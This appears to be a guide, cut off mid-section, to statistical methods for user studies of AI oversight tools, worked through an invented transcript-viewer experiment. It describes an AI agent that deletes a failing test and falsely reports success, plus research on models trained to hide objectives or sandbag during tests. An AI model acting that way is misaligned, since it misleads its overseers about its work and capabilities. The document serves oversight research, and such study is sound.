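# Statistical standards for user studies that evaluate alignment tools

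## Alignment tools, user studies and the statistics they need

An alignment tool is software or a procedure that helps people inspect, audit, correct or oversee an AI system. To test such a tool, its makers usually run a user study in which people do an oversight task with the tool and with an alternative, and the researchers compare the results. The most important participants are practitioners, whose jobs already include this work, such as safety researchers, auditors and red-teamers (testers who attack a system to expose its faults). Many of these studies have a dozen practitioners or fewer. At that size, one or two unusual participants can change the result, so the choice of statistical methods matters a great deal.

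The tools come in several kinds. Transcript viewers help people read the record of what an AI agent did; Transluce's Docent, for example, summarises, clusters and searches these records. Auditing and red-teaming aids help people deliberately draw out bad behaviour. In Petri, which Anthropic launched in October 2025, one model puts the target model (the one being examined) through simulated scenarios, and another scores the transcripts. Interpretability interfaces such as Neuronpedia let people explore and alter a model's internal workings. Rating aids support the people whose judgements of model outputs developers use in training and evaluation. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes one that breaks two competing answers into separate claims and links the related ones.

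### Why the studies are small

Experts are scarce. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people test a system for auditing shopping chatbots, but interviewed four professionals who act on audit findings. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) had eight participants test their interface for following AI agents, and they list the small sample among the study's limitations.

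Sessions are also long. In *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 14 researchers reviewed finished agent runs in two interfaces. Each interface took 50 minutes, with 20 for a demonstration and tutorial, 20 for the review itself and 10 for a questionnaire. With an introduction, a further survey and an interview, each participant spent most of two hours to produce 40 minutes of measured work. Participants also each supplied two research goals in advance, and an agent worked on each goal for an average of 84 minutes. Human studies of interpretability methods are usually expensive as well, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

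User studies also have to keep pace with new models. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe evaluators who face transcripts of hundreds of pages while capable new agents arrive more and more often, leaving less time to examine each one. A team that spends six months recruiting practitioners may produce a careful result about a model that is no longer in use.

None of this applies to every alignment tool. For a single experiment on fact-checking AI-written sentences, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited 475 people through the crowd-work site Prolific (*Human-AI Complementarity*). People can check a sentence against a web search without being safety engineers, but reading an agent's logs for signs of sabotage may well require that expertise.

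### Twelve engineers and a transcript viewer

Suppose a team has built a transcript viewer and wants to know whether it helps safety engineers notice misbehaviour. The study and its numbers are invented, but evaluators do look for misbehaviour in transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes transcripts as including the task instruction, the agent's commentary and its tool calls. The institute's evaluations generate thousands of them. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how CAISI, a US government centre, uses software to search transcripts for agents that cheat on their tests.

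The team takes 40 short transcripts and plants misbehaviour in half of them. In one, the agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests pass. Because the team planted the misbehaviour, it knows the correct answer for every transcript (the ground truth). Twelve engineers each review 20 transcripts in the viewer and the other 20 as plain logs, with ten planted cases in each set. They judge whether the agent misbehaved in each transcript, and their score is the percentage of judgements that match the ground truth. Guessing would give a score of about 50%. Six engineers start with the viewer and six with the logs, and the team alternates which set of transcripts goes with which tool. At five minutes a transcript, each engineer works for more than three hours.

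This is a within-subjects design, in which each participant uses every version being compared. In a between-subjects design, each participant uses only one, so six engineers would use the viewer and six others would use the logs.

| Engineer | Plain logs (%) | Viewer (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 80 | +35 |
| 2 | 55 | 85 | +30 |
| 3 | 40 | 65 | +25 |
| 4 | 70 | 85 | +15 |
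| 5 | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| 6 | 75 | 85 | +10 |
| 7 | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| 8 | 55 | 60 | +5 |
| 9 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 10 | 55 | 50 | −5 |
| 11 | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| 12 | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Mean | 60 | 70 | +10 |

### The size of the effect

The mean difference, which is the average of the last column, is 10 percentage points in favour of the viewer. It is the most useful single number in the study because it is in units a team lead can weigh against the cost of switching tools.

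The mean also hides how much the engineers' results varied. Engineer 1 gained 35 points, while engineers 11 and 12 did worse with the viewer. The standard deviation measures this spread. To calculate it, we square each engineer's distance from the mean, add up the squares, divide by the number of engineers minus one, and take the square root. For the differences, the squares add up to 2,450. Dividing by 11 gives 222.7, and the square root is 14.9 points. The same calculation gives 13.3 points for the plain-log scores and 11.9 for the viewer scores.

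A standardized effect size is a mean difference divided by a standard deviation, which lets readers compare results from different scales. The catch is that there is more than one standard deviation to choose from. Cohen's d uses the spread of the scores themselves, pooled across the two tools, which here comes to 12.6 points:

d = 10 / 12.6 = 0.79

The version for paired data, d_z, uses the spread of each person's own difference:

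d_z = mean difference / standard deviation of the differences = 10 / 14.9 = 0.67

Percentages behave like ordinary continuous measurements only when they are not too close to 0 or 100. *Crossing effects in the tactile temporal order judgment task* states this condition for its own use of d_z. Scores between 40 and 85 are far enough from both ends.

The gap between d and d_z depends on how strongly engineers' scores with the logs and with the viewer are correlated. In the table the correlation is about 0.3. If it were 0.8, engineers who did well with the logs would nearly always do well with the viewer, and the differences between their two scores would vary less, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. The viewer would still add 10 points and d would still be 0.79, but d_z would rise to 1.25. In *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, Lakens (2013)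 argues that an effect size that takes this correlation into account is the best summary when the question is about change within a person. That is reasonable if the paper says which version of the effect size it reports, because an unlabeled "effect size of 1.25" could mean a very large improvement or a modest but consistent one.

### The precision of the estimate

Twelve other engineers would have produced a different average. The standard error estimates how far the mean difference would typically stray from one such repetition to the next:

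standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √n = 14.9 / √12 = 4.3 points

Because of the square root, precision is expensive. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people, in this case 48 engineers.

For a between-subjects design the formula has to carry the spread of both groups:

standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

With six engineers per tool and the same spreads as in the table, the standard error of the difference is √(13.3²/6 + 11.9²/6), or 7.3 points. A between-subjects study would need about 17 engineers in each group, 34 in all, to match the precision of a study in which twelve engineers each use both tools. This is the main reason researchers with few participants prefer within-subjects designs. They need fewer people partly because each person provides two scores, and partly because comparing people with themselves removes the effect of general ability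 from the difference.

A 95% confidence interval extends either side of the mean difference by the standard error times a factor that depends on the sample size (2.2 for twelve pairs, falling towards 1.96 in large samples). Here the interval is 10 ± 9.5, or 0.5 to 19.5 points. If the team repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true mean difference, which is the average over an unlimited population of similar engineers. The calculation treats the choice of engineers as the only source of chance, but different transcripts or a different target model would also change the result.

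### p-values, errors and power

The p-value is the probability of getting a mean difference at least as far from zero as the one observed, if the viewer has no effect on average and the test's other assumptions hold. The usual test for paired scores divides the mean difference by its standard error to get a t-statistic, here 10 / 4.3 = 2.3, which for twelve pairs corresponds to p = 0.04. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

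A p-value of 0.04 means that if the viewer had no effect, and the test's other assumptions held, there would be a 4% chance of data at least as extreme as those observed. It does not mean that there is a 4% chance that the viewer is useless. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to this common misinterpretation and related ones.

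Readers can also use the t-statistic to recover an effect size that a paper has left out, since d_z = t / √n. In the example, d_z is 2.32 / √12 = 0.67, as before. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* points out that t tends to rise with more participants because the mean becomes more precise, while d_z does not, apart from a small-sample bias. A large t may therefore reflect a large sample rather than a large effect.

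A significance test can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a significant result when the tool makes no difference. In that case, a 0.05 threshold limits the chance of a false positive to one in twenty, provided the test's assumptions are met. A false negative is a non-significant result when the tool does make a difference. Power is the probability of avoiding a false negative when the tool has an effect of a stated size.

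The stated effect size matters because a study's power depends on it. If individual differences have a standard deviation of 15 points and the viewer truly adds 15 points, a study of twelve engineers has a power of about 88%. The power falls to about 56% for a true gain of 10 points and about 18% for 5 points. When power is low, the estimates that do reach significance also tend to exaggerate the effect.

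### What the interval adds

Imagine a second study of the same viewer, with 1,200 engineers and a mean difference of 0.9 points. With a standard deviation of 15 it too would give p = 0.04. Going by p-values, the two studies agree. Their intervals have little in common: 0.5 to 19.5 points for the small study, 0.05 to 1.75 for the large one. The large study has ruled out any improvement big enough to care about. The small one has ruled out a loss and an improvement of more than about 20 points, and it has left open nearly everything between. ("Ruled out" here means outside the 95% interval, which is a standard of evidence and falls short of proof.)

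The same goes for results that miss significance. If the twelve engineers had gained 5 points on average, with the same spread, the p-value would have been 0.27 and the interval −4.5 to 14.5. A paper could truthfully report "no significant difference", but readers would be wrong to conclude that the viewer does not help, because the data are compatible with a 14-point gain. "Inconclusive" is a better word. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the result on participants' knowledge in a study of 61 non-experts, which compared its interpretability interface with an existing one.

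Readers can often roughly reconstruct a missing confidence interval from a published p-value. Participants in the AgentGUI study took 90 seconds per question with the new interface and 145 with the older dashboard, which the abstract reports as 38% faster with p = 0.023. For eight pairs, that p-value corresponds to a t-statistic of about 2.9. Dividing the 55-second difference by 2.9 gives a standard error of about 19 seconds, and a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 100 seconds. The conversion is only approximate because Zhao and colleagues used a permutation test, which reshuffles the data instead of relying on the t-distribution. Even so, the interval is wide enough to matter in practice, since few teams would value saving 10 seconds per question as much as saving 100.

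Confidence intervals seem to help readers. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found that people make fewer mistakes with estimates and intervals than with significance tests, and are less likely to say flatly that an effect does or doesn't exist. Many still overstate how certain it is that a given interval contains the true value.

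## What a small study can and cannot establish

The interval for the transcript viewer, 0.5 to 19.5 points, bears on only one claim, that engineers do better with the viewer on average. A paper about the viewer might make other claims too, and the table below orders the possible claims from least to most demanding.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The viewer has usability problems | An observer sees someone get stuck |
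| Some engineer can catch misbehaviour with it | One success, scored against ground truth, that luck is unlikely to explain |
| Engineers prefer it | Choices by a fair sample of engineers who have tried both tools |
| It improves performance on average | Scores with and without it, from enough engineers to give a useful interval |
| It makes deployed systems safer | Fewer harmful failures in real use than in similar systems that teams check without it |

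Evidence for one claim about a tool does not establish another. Engineers can prefer a tool that does not change their accuracy, and a tool that raises their accuracy in a study may not improve deployed systems.

### Finding usability problems

One engineer who can't work out how to search a transcript is enough to show that the viewer has a problem. Sample size matters when the team wants to know whether it has missed other problems.

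If a problem affects a proportion p of users, each participant has a 1 − p chance of not running into it. The chance that n independent participants all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it appears at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a problem affects 10% of users, the chance that at least one of twelve participants encounters it is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. That leaves a 28% chance that the team misses it, and the team would need 29 participants to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The calculation is valid only if the participants resemble the real users, their tasks take them to the faulty part of the tool, and the observer recognises the problem.

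Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, used the same formula to predict what share of an interface's problems a study would find, with p as the average across problems. They fitted it to 11 evaluations of software and found a mean p of 0.31. At that value, five participants would find 84% of the problems, which is roughly where the popular rule that "five users are enough" comes from. But p ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 between evaluations, so five participants could find anywhere from 47% to 99% of the problems. Borsci, Macredie and colleagues, in *Reviewing and Extending the Five-User Assumption*, argue that people often adopt the rule with little understanding of its basis.

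Even with the right average, the formula can overestimate how many problems participants will find, because some problems are much easier to find than others. Suppose half of the viewer's problems each affect 50% of users and the other half each affect 2%. The average is 26%, and the formula predicts that twelve participants will find 97% of the problems. They would actually find nearly all of the common ones and about a fifth of the rare ones, which is 61% of all the problems.

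The choice of participants matters as well. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) tested 60 users and then drew random sets from them. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems, while others found only 55%. The worst set of ten found 80%.

A count of problems also ignores how serious they are. *Why and when five test users aren't enough* reports that the formula held for simple counts in one data set, but that an analysis of frequency and severity showed the results could be highly misleading. This is a concern for alignment tools, where ten engineers may complain about the font while only one misses an act of sabotage because the viewer's summary left out a tool call.

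Small rounds of testing are still a sensible way to improve a tool, since the team can fix the problems it finds and test again. Nielsen and Landauer estimated that for a medium-sized project, up to 16 evaluations would be worth their cost, and four would give the best ratio of benefit to cost. Each problem found this way is real, but it is a mistake to treat the list as complete, for example by stating that five users "confirmed" that an interface has no serious faults.

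### When nobody fails

Suppose all twelve engineers catch the transcript in which the agent deletes a failing test. A perfect record is encouraging, but it doesn't show that engineers never miss such a case. If they miss it at a rate m, the chance of no misses among twelve is (1 − m)¹². The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 22%

The perfect record is therefore compatible with engineers missing this case one time in five. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the bound for small medical studies in which no patient has a bad reaction, and warns against concluding that such a treatment is harmless. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a simpler version, 3/n, for samples above 30. For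 twelve people, 3/n gives 25%, which is a little too high.

The upper bound for the viewer alone is worse, at 39%, because only six of the twelve engineers read that transcript in the viewer. The other six read it as a plain log. The team would need 59 engineers with no misses to lower the bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

If twelve engineers each see ten planted cases in the viewer, their 120 judgements are not independent, because a careful engineer is careful on all ten cases and an obvious case is obvious to everyone. Even if the engineers caught every case, it would therefore be wrong to count judgements instead of people and put the bound on the miss rate at 2.5%.

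The bound also depends on which cases the team planted. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm as well as how many patients it followed. The equivalent check here is whether the planted cases were hard enough that someone could miss them.

### One success and four teams

A single person can show that success with a tool is possible, if luck is an unlikely explanation. Three of the engineers judged 17 of 20 transcripts correctly with the viewer. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about once in 780 attempts, and the chance that at least one of twelve coin-tossers would do so is about 1.5%. So at least one engineer can very probably detect misbehaviour with the viewer. That engineer might have managed without it, though, since Engineer 11 got 16 of 20 right with plain logs.

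Auditing games, in which auditors look for a hidden behaviour deliberately trained into a model, give the same kind of evidence on a larger scale. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. Four teams tried to work out what the objective was, and three succeeded, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*.

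The three successes show that people can uncover an objective that a model has been trained to conceal. They give only a rough estimate of how often people would succeed, because the exact 95% interval around the observed rate of three out of four (75%) runs from 19% to 99%.

The result also can't show how much any one tool contributed. Teams differ in skill, luck and the leads they follow, and a team with several methods might have succeeded without any particular one. Even a randomised version would be unreliable with so few teams. If two of the four would succeed whatever tools they had, a useless tool given to two teams at random would have a one in six chance of going to exactly those two, and it would then appear to work perfectly.

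Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a game in which a single team of auditors examined five models. Two of the models sandbagged, meaning they hid a capability during tests. The other three were innocent, so the researchers could check for false alarms. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly and had wrongly flagged all three innocent ones. The researchers then let them train the models as part of the investigation, and after another 80 person-hours they had classified two of the five correctly.

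One more correct answer is weak evidence for training as an auditing method, since the auditors had also spent 50% more time on the same models. The record of how they reached that answer is more persuasive, because training on a single worked example sharply raised the scores of a sandbagging model they had missed, which led them to identify it. The failures are also informative, because one well-resourced team getting most of its answers wrong refutes the claim that its methods always work. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate from one team and ten models (five of them from a practice game).

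More games would help, but people can't replay a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues give this as a reason to have AI agents play instead.

### From preference to safer systems

Twelve people can reveal a strong preference. If engineers had no preference between the viewer and the logs, each choice would be like a coin toss, and a split of ten to two or wider would occur about 4% of the time. A split of nine to three would not be statistically significant (p = 0.15). The sample has to be fair, however, and a team that asks its colleagues about its own tool will probably get answers that favor the tool.

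The twelve engineers' scores can barely support a claim that the viewer improves average performance, and they can't support a claim about how much. A power calculation made before the study shows how many more engineers the team would need.

A small study gives much weaker evidence that a tool makes systems safer. Planted misbehaviour may differ from misbehaviour that arises naturally, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) states that it is unclear whether the benefit tools show in auditing games transfers to naturally occurring behaviour. Results also depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, average success across tools was 51% on models trained in one way and 22% on models trained in another.

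Real misbehaviour is also likely to be rarer than in the study, where it appears in half of the transcripts. Suppose engineers with the viewer catch 70% of misbehaviour and wrongly flag 30% of innocent transcripts, which fits their average score. Among 10,000 transcripts with ten real cases, they would catch seven and raise about 3,000 false alarms. Someone would then have to pick out the seven and fix the cause before any deployed system became safer. A session with twelve engineers cannot show whether the viewer leads to safer systems. To test that directly, researchers would have to follow many teams over months and count serious failures.

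### The case for small qualitative studies

A tool's makers can learn much of what they need to know without measuring a rate or an average. Before building their interface for reviewing agent runs, Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose runs lasted from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. Participants described difficulty seeing how an agent's outputs advanced their research goals, and one had turned to a separate knowledge-graph tool to track which hypotheses supported or contradicted each other. Twelve interviews can't show what share of researchers have this difficulty, but they show that it exists and what people do about it, which is enough to justify building something.

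Interviews and comments can also explain results that ratings cannot. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 practitioners at IBM who wrote criteria for an AI judge to use in evaluating other models' outputs. Ratings of trust in the judge did not differ significantly between tasks or between two ways of judging. In written comments, however, one participant came to trust the judge because of its explanations, while another complained that it followed its own opinions instead of the criteria. Some participants also told the judge to review each summary independently, which suggested to the researchers that these participants had misunderstood how it worked. A designer can act on any of these observations, even one that came from a single person.

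Qualitative work has its own standards. Two researchers on the EvalAssist study separately identified themes in the participants' criteria, then compared their results and settled disagreements by discussion. This guards against one person finding only what they hoped to find, but it doesn't correct for who took part, and some participants had used EvalAssist before. The participants' comments are good evidence of how people can use the tool, but weaker evidence of how newcomers would respond to it.

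### When the abstract claims too much

The most common problem with small studies is that authors describe the results as supporting a claim that needs stronger evidence. The abstract is the best place to check for this, because authors have the most reason to leave out qualifications there.

Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*, propose a new format for AI model documentation. They write in the abstract that it "empowers practitioners to efficiently assess, select, and adopt LLMs". The user study behind this claim was a survey of 23 volunteers. For each of three models, participants compared the original documentation with the new version and chose which they preferred for quick understanding and which they would consult. They chose the new version 58 out of 62 times on the first question and 61 out of 63 times on the second.

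Those numbers support a claim about preference. Participants never had to select a model, and nobody timed them, so the study can't show that they selected better models or worked more efficiently. All participants also saw the materials in the same order. Even the evidence on preference is less precise than it looks, because the 62 choices came from at most 23 people, most of whom answered for all three models. The abstract doesn't mention these limits, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge many of them later in the paper, where they call the study a pilot and note that it did not directly measure task success or errors.

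Ashktorab and colleagues stay closer to their data in their abstract. They report that users ran more evaluations when the AI judge scored outputs one at a time than when it compared them in pairs. The software logged every evaluation, so they could count them directly.

Readers can make the same check on any paper by comparing the main verb in the abstract with what participants did. For the transcript viewer, "helped twelve engineers identify planted misbehaviour" would pass, but "makes AI agents safer" would not, because no one in the study deployed an agent.

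## Choosing participants: practitioners, stand-ins and AI agents

The transcript viewer's team recruited safety engineers because they are the people it wants to help. It could instead have recruited stand-ins, people who do the task in a practitioner's place, such as students, freelancers or crowd workers. Stand-ins are cheaper and much easier to find, so a study can include more of them and estimate the average gain more precisely. But that estimate applies to stand-ins, and practitioners may gain more, less or nothing.

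Suppose the team also recruits 120 computer science students, who gain 14 points on average, with the same spread of differences as the engineers. The standard error is 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 for the engineers, and the 95% interval is about 11 to 17 points. This is a good estimate of the viewer's effect on students, but using it for engineers adds a second source of error, the gap between the two groups' true gains. Recruiting more students does not reduce this gap.

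typical error = √(standard error² + gap²)

With these numbers, a study of 120 students gives a better estimate of the engineers' gain than a study of twelve engineers if the gap is smaller than about 4 points, and a worse one if it is larger. Nobody knows the size of the gap in advance.

### How skill changes the result

Researchers in software engineering face the same choice and usually pick students. In *The Price of Using Students*, Sjøberg and Bergersen (2018) found that only 8% of the 1,752 participants in recently published experiments were professionals. They warn that participants' skill can reverse which tool is better. In one experiment they cite, pair programming (two developers working together on the same code) helped junior developers and hindered senior ones. In another, a set of standard design solutions mostly hindered students and mostly helped the most experienced professionals.

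The viewer study shows weak signs of the same problem. The seven engineers who scored below 60% with plain logs gained 16 points on average, while the five who scored 70% or more gained one point. If the viewer mainly helps people who are bad at reading logs, students will probably gain more than engineers. However, some of this pattern is due to luck. With 20 transcripts, chance typically moves a score by about 11 points, and engineers who were unlucky with the logs would tend to improve with any second tool.

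Professionals generally seem to do better than students. Serafini, Horstmann and Naiakshina (2024), in *Engaging Company Developers in Security Research Studies*, note that company developers outperformed both freelancers and computer science students in earlier research. However, Sjøberg and Bergersen point out that students who have just learned a technology may be better at it than professionals who haven't used it lately.

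### Seventy-one students and four practitioners

Whether a participant is a stand-in depends on the study's claim. Park and colleagues wanted to know whether AI assistance helps ordinary users audit a shopping chatbot, so students were a reasonable choice. The 71 students came from a single university course, and most had never done red-teaming. Each spent 12 minutes trying to make the chatbot fail without assistance, and 12 minutes with AI agents that proposed attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. About half did the unassisted session first.

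The students' mean success rate rose from 4.0% without assistance to 14.2% with it (p < 0.001). Thirty students did better with assistance, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way. Park and colleagues also print every student's results, which show that each person's percentage is based on few attempts. One student went from zero successes in three attempts to two in three, and another went from two in three to one in three. With so few attempts per student, the study can show that assistance raised the average, but not which students benefit. The task may have been too hard or too short to reveal a difference for the 35 with no successes.

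The success rate also depends on the students' own verdicts, because no independent expert checked whether the chatbot had failed. Students with assistance saw an AI agent's assessment before giving their own, and when the agent flagged a failure, they chose the same category as the agent 96% of the time. Park and colleagues acknowledge that part of the increase may come from how students judged the responses.

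The four practitioners provided evidence that the students could not have, since few students have had to decide which failures a company should fix. In sessions of about an hour, the practitioners tried the tool, reviewed some of the students' audits and described what they would need before acting on a finding. One wanted to replay a successful attack after a fix to see whether it still worked. They also disagreed about where to start. One looked first at the most common type of failure, another put severity before frequency, and a third would escalate privacy and fairness problems however rare they were.

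These interviews show that such needs exist, though all four practitioners worked at or with the same e-commerce platform, and other companies may work differently. The study didn't compare practitioners' success rates with and without assistance, so it doesn't show that the tool makes them better auditors. A hurried reader could miss this because the abstract calls the 71 participants "auditors" without mentioning that they were students.

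### Freelancers and a model that knows more

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies of scalable oversight, the problem of checking AI systems that know more than the people checking them. They needed participants without much specialist knowledge, so they could recruit online.

In the first study, 192 people from Prolific each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). They first answered alone, then questioned a language model they knew was usually right, and could then change their answers. Half of them read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after people consulted the model, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. The arguments made no significant difference overall, although in an exploratory analysis they helped when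 the model was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues worried that people on Prolific might not be very committed, and participants in the first study had spent only about seven minutes on each question. For the second study, they hired Upwork freelancers who had done well on a short trial version. Each freelancer earned at least $840 for answering 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw a model's answer to each question, and a random half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up.

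The researchers chose the sample size by simulation. This generally means creating many artificial data sets in which the tool has a chosen effect, running the planned test on each, and counting how often the result is significant. They found that 106 participants would give 90% power to detect an improvement of four correct answers out of 48, or about 8 percentage points.

The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them answered 73% of questions correctly, against 74% for the others (p = 0.19). The reported standard deviations imply a 95% interval from roughly a 3-point loss to a 1-point gain, which rules out the 8-point improvement the study was designed to detect. Participants in both groups also became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

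Results can also depend on the participants and their circumstances. The freelancers took part in two waves, and in the first, the group with suggestions did significantly worse. For the second wave, the researchers changed the instructions and added $15 for each correct answer, and the disadvantage disappeared. That may be chance, since the second wave had only 39 people, but the result may also depend on how a study pays its participants. At least one freelancer handed the work to someone else, which the rules allowed.

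A separate group of ten people worked without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two scored higher than all 106 freelancers in the main study, and two scored lower than almost all the freelancers. Because the group was small and its scores varied so much, the 95% interval for its average runs from about 64% to 82%.

### AI agents as participants

Some researchers now test tools with AI agents instead of people. They give an agent an oversight task with and without the tool, and treat the improvement as a measure of the tool's value. Unlike people, agents can repeat the same audit as many times as the budget allows.

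Sheshadri and colleagues ran an AI agent on 56 target models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. The agent had either chat access alone or chat access plus one of 12 additional tools. The researchers ran it 16 times for every combination of model and set-up, about 11,600 runs in total. With chat alone, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, in which a second model writes many passages of text for the target model to continue, it did so in 58.0%. Each figure comes from 896 runs, so chance variation between runs can't explain a difference that large.

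Thousands of runs can show which tools help a particular agent on a particular set of models, and on which of those models a tool helps most. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with the best tool. The records of the runs also help explain failures. The agent never used a simpler version of that tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

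However, the results may not apply to a different agent. *Would this change your answer?* tested whether agents could predict if a specific edit to a prompt would change a target model's behaviour. The agents saw a transcript, and some could also use one of three tools that describe the model's internal activity. The scores below are AUROCs, the probability that an agent rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 0.5.

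| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions on these 1,294 claims. The natural-language autoencoder made almost no difference to two of the agents, but it made the predictions of the third, Gemini, much worse. A researcher who tested only Gemini would have concluded that the tool was harmful.

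An agent may differ from an engineer even more than a student does. An agent can read a hundred pages of logs without getting tired, so it may gain nothing from a viewer designed to save human attention. It may also find a clue in thousands of lines of output that no engineer would read. Extra runs make the estimate for the agent more precise, but, like extra students, they don't reduce the gap between the stand-in and the engineers.

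Agents can still improve a human study. The viewer team could give an agent only the viewer's summaries and see which planted cases it misses. If a summary leaves out the deleted test, the agent will probably miss that case, and the team can fix the summary before using an engineer's time.

### When agents are the real users

All of this assumes that a person will use the tool, but increasingly an agent will. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that capable agents could help audit new models before release, and one practitioner interviewed by Park and colleagues said of red-teaming staff, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents." If only agents will use a tool, agent runs test it directly, and the twelve engineers are stand-ins for the agents.

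This is a good argument for testing such tools on agents, as long as the test uses the same agent that will do the work. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, and they expect that how researchers package a tool may matter less as agents become more capable. Results from one generation of agents therefore need to be checked on the next.

Even when agents operate a tool, there is reason to include people in the study, because someone still has to decide whether to believe the agent's report and may not examine it closely. In the study by Park and colleagues, students submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without edits. A useful human study of a tool that agents operate would plant errors in some of the agents' reports and measure how often practitioners notice them.

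### Recruiting colleagues

The easiest practitioners to recruit are the authors' own colleagues. They have the right jobs, but they may have seen early versions of the tool and may want the project to succeed. They also tend to share the authors' habits, so a viewer built around one team's way of reading logs may suit only that team.

Colleagues are a sensible choice for finding usability problems. But to estimate the average gain, the team should recruit mostly from other organisations and exclude anyone who helped design the tool. The paper should state how many participants knew the authors and report their results separately. Readers should be wary if a published paper uses a phrase such as "twelve expert practitioners" without mentioning where they work or how the authors found them.

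Outside practitioners usually need a reason to take part. Sjøberg and Bergersen recommend paying practitioners' employers so that they can participate during working hours. People willing to give up their spare time may be unusual in ways that affect the result. In Sjøberg and Bergersen's own experiments with hundreds of professionals, almost everyone turned up. The literature offers little guidance on how much to pay. Serafini and colleagues found that security studies with developers often fail to report pay and session length.

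### Reporting expertise

Many papers describe expertise in years of experience, which is a poor measure of skill. Sjøberg and Bergersen put the correlation between experience and performance at about 0.30 across their own studies, which means experience accounts for only about 9% of the variation in performance. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) cites two studies with conflicting results on whether experience predicts secure programming. One, of 307 GitHub users, found differences by years of experience, while the other found no significant effect of years spent using Java.

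Recent experience of the specific task is more useful. For the viewer, that might be the number of agent transcripts an engineer has reviewed in the past three months. The paper should give exact figures instead of bands such as "3–5 years", because grouping discards information. Students' experience is better measured in months, because most would score zero if it were measured in years.

A pretest is better than either, because it measures skill directly. Everyone does the same short task before the experiment, and the researchers use the scores to balance the groups or adjust the results. For example, the engineers could all judge ten extra transcripts as plain logs. The team could then check whether less skilled engineers gain more from the viewer, without the distortion caused by using the same scores to measure both skill and improvement.

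### Testing whether stand-ins behave like practitioners

Researchers can test whether students are good stand-ins for engineers by giving both groups the same tasks and comparing their gains. In the invented example, the students gained 14 points and the engineers 10. The standard error of that 4-point difference is √(4.3² + 1.4²), or 4.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −6 to 14, which is too wide to show that students are good stand-ins.

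The team would need about 50 engineers to estimate the difference to within 5 points, and with that many it would have little need for the students.

Smaller checks can still help. The team can see whether students and engineers miss the same transcripts, which would suggest that they find the same things difficult. It can also use the pretest to see whether students' gain from the viewer changes with skill. If the best students score about as well as the engineers on the pretest and gain as much as the weaker students, engineers are more likely to gain a similar amount. If the gain shrinks as skill rises, the 14-point average is probably too high for engineers.

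A team that can't make these checks can at least limit its claim to the people it tested. *Security Incentivization* (2026), which tested whether small payments lead students to write more secure code, reports that incentives can help people with little security knowledge and describes the effect on experienced professionals as an open question.

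## Measuring whether the tool improves oversight

If a tool improves oversight, people who use it should catch more problems without raising more false alarms. The main outcome should therefore be how well participants' judgements match the ground truth. Researchers often also record time, confidence, trust, preference and workload (usually measured with the NASA-TLX questionnaire). These are useful secondary outcomes, but any of them can improve while people's judgements stay the same or get worse. For example, an engineer who skims a transcript finishes sooner, but may overlook a deleted test and still feel confident.

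### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is a flawed transcript that the engineer flags, and a miss is a flawed transcript that the engineer passes. A false alarm is an innocent transcript that the engineer flags. Suppose a thirteenth engineer joins the viewer study and gets these results:

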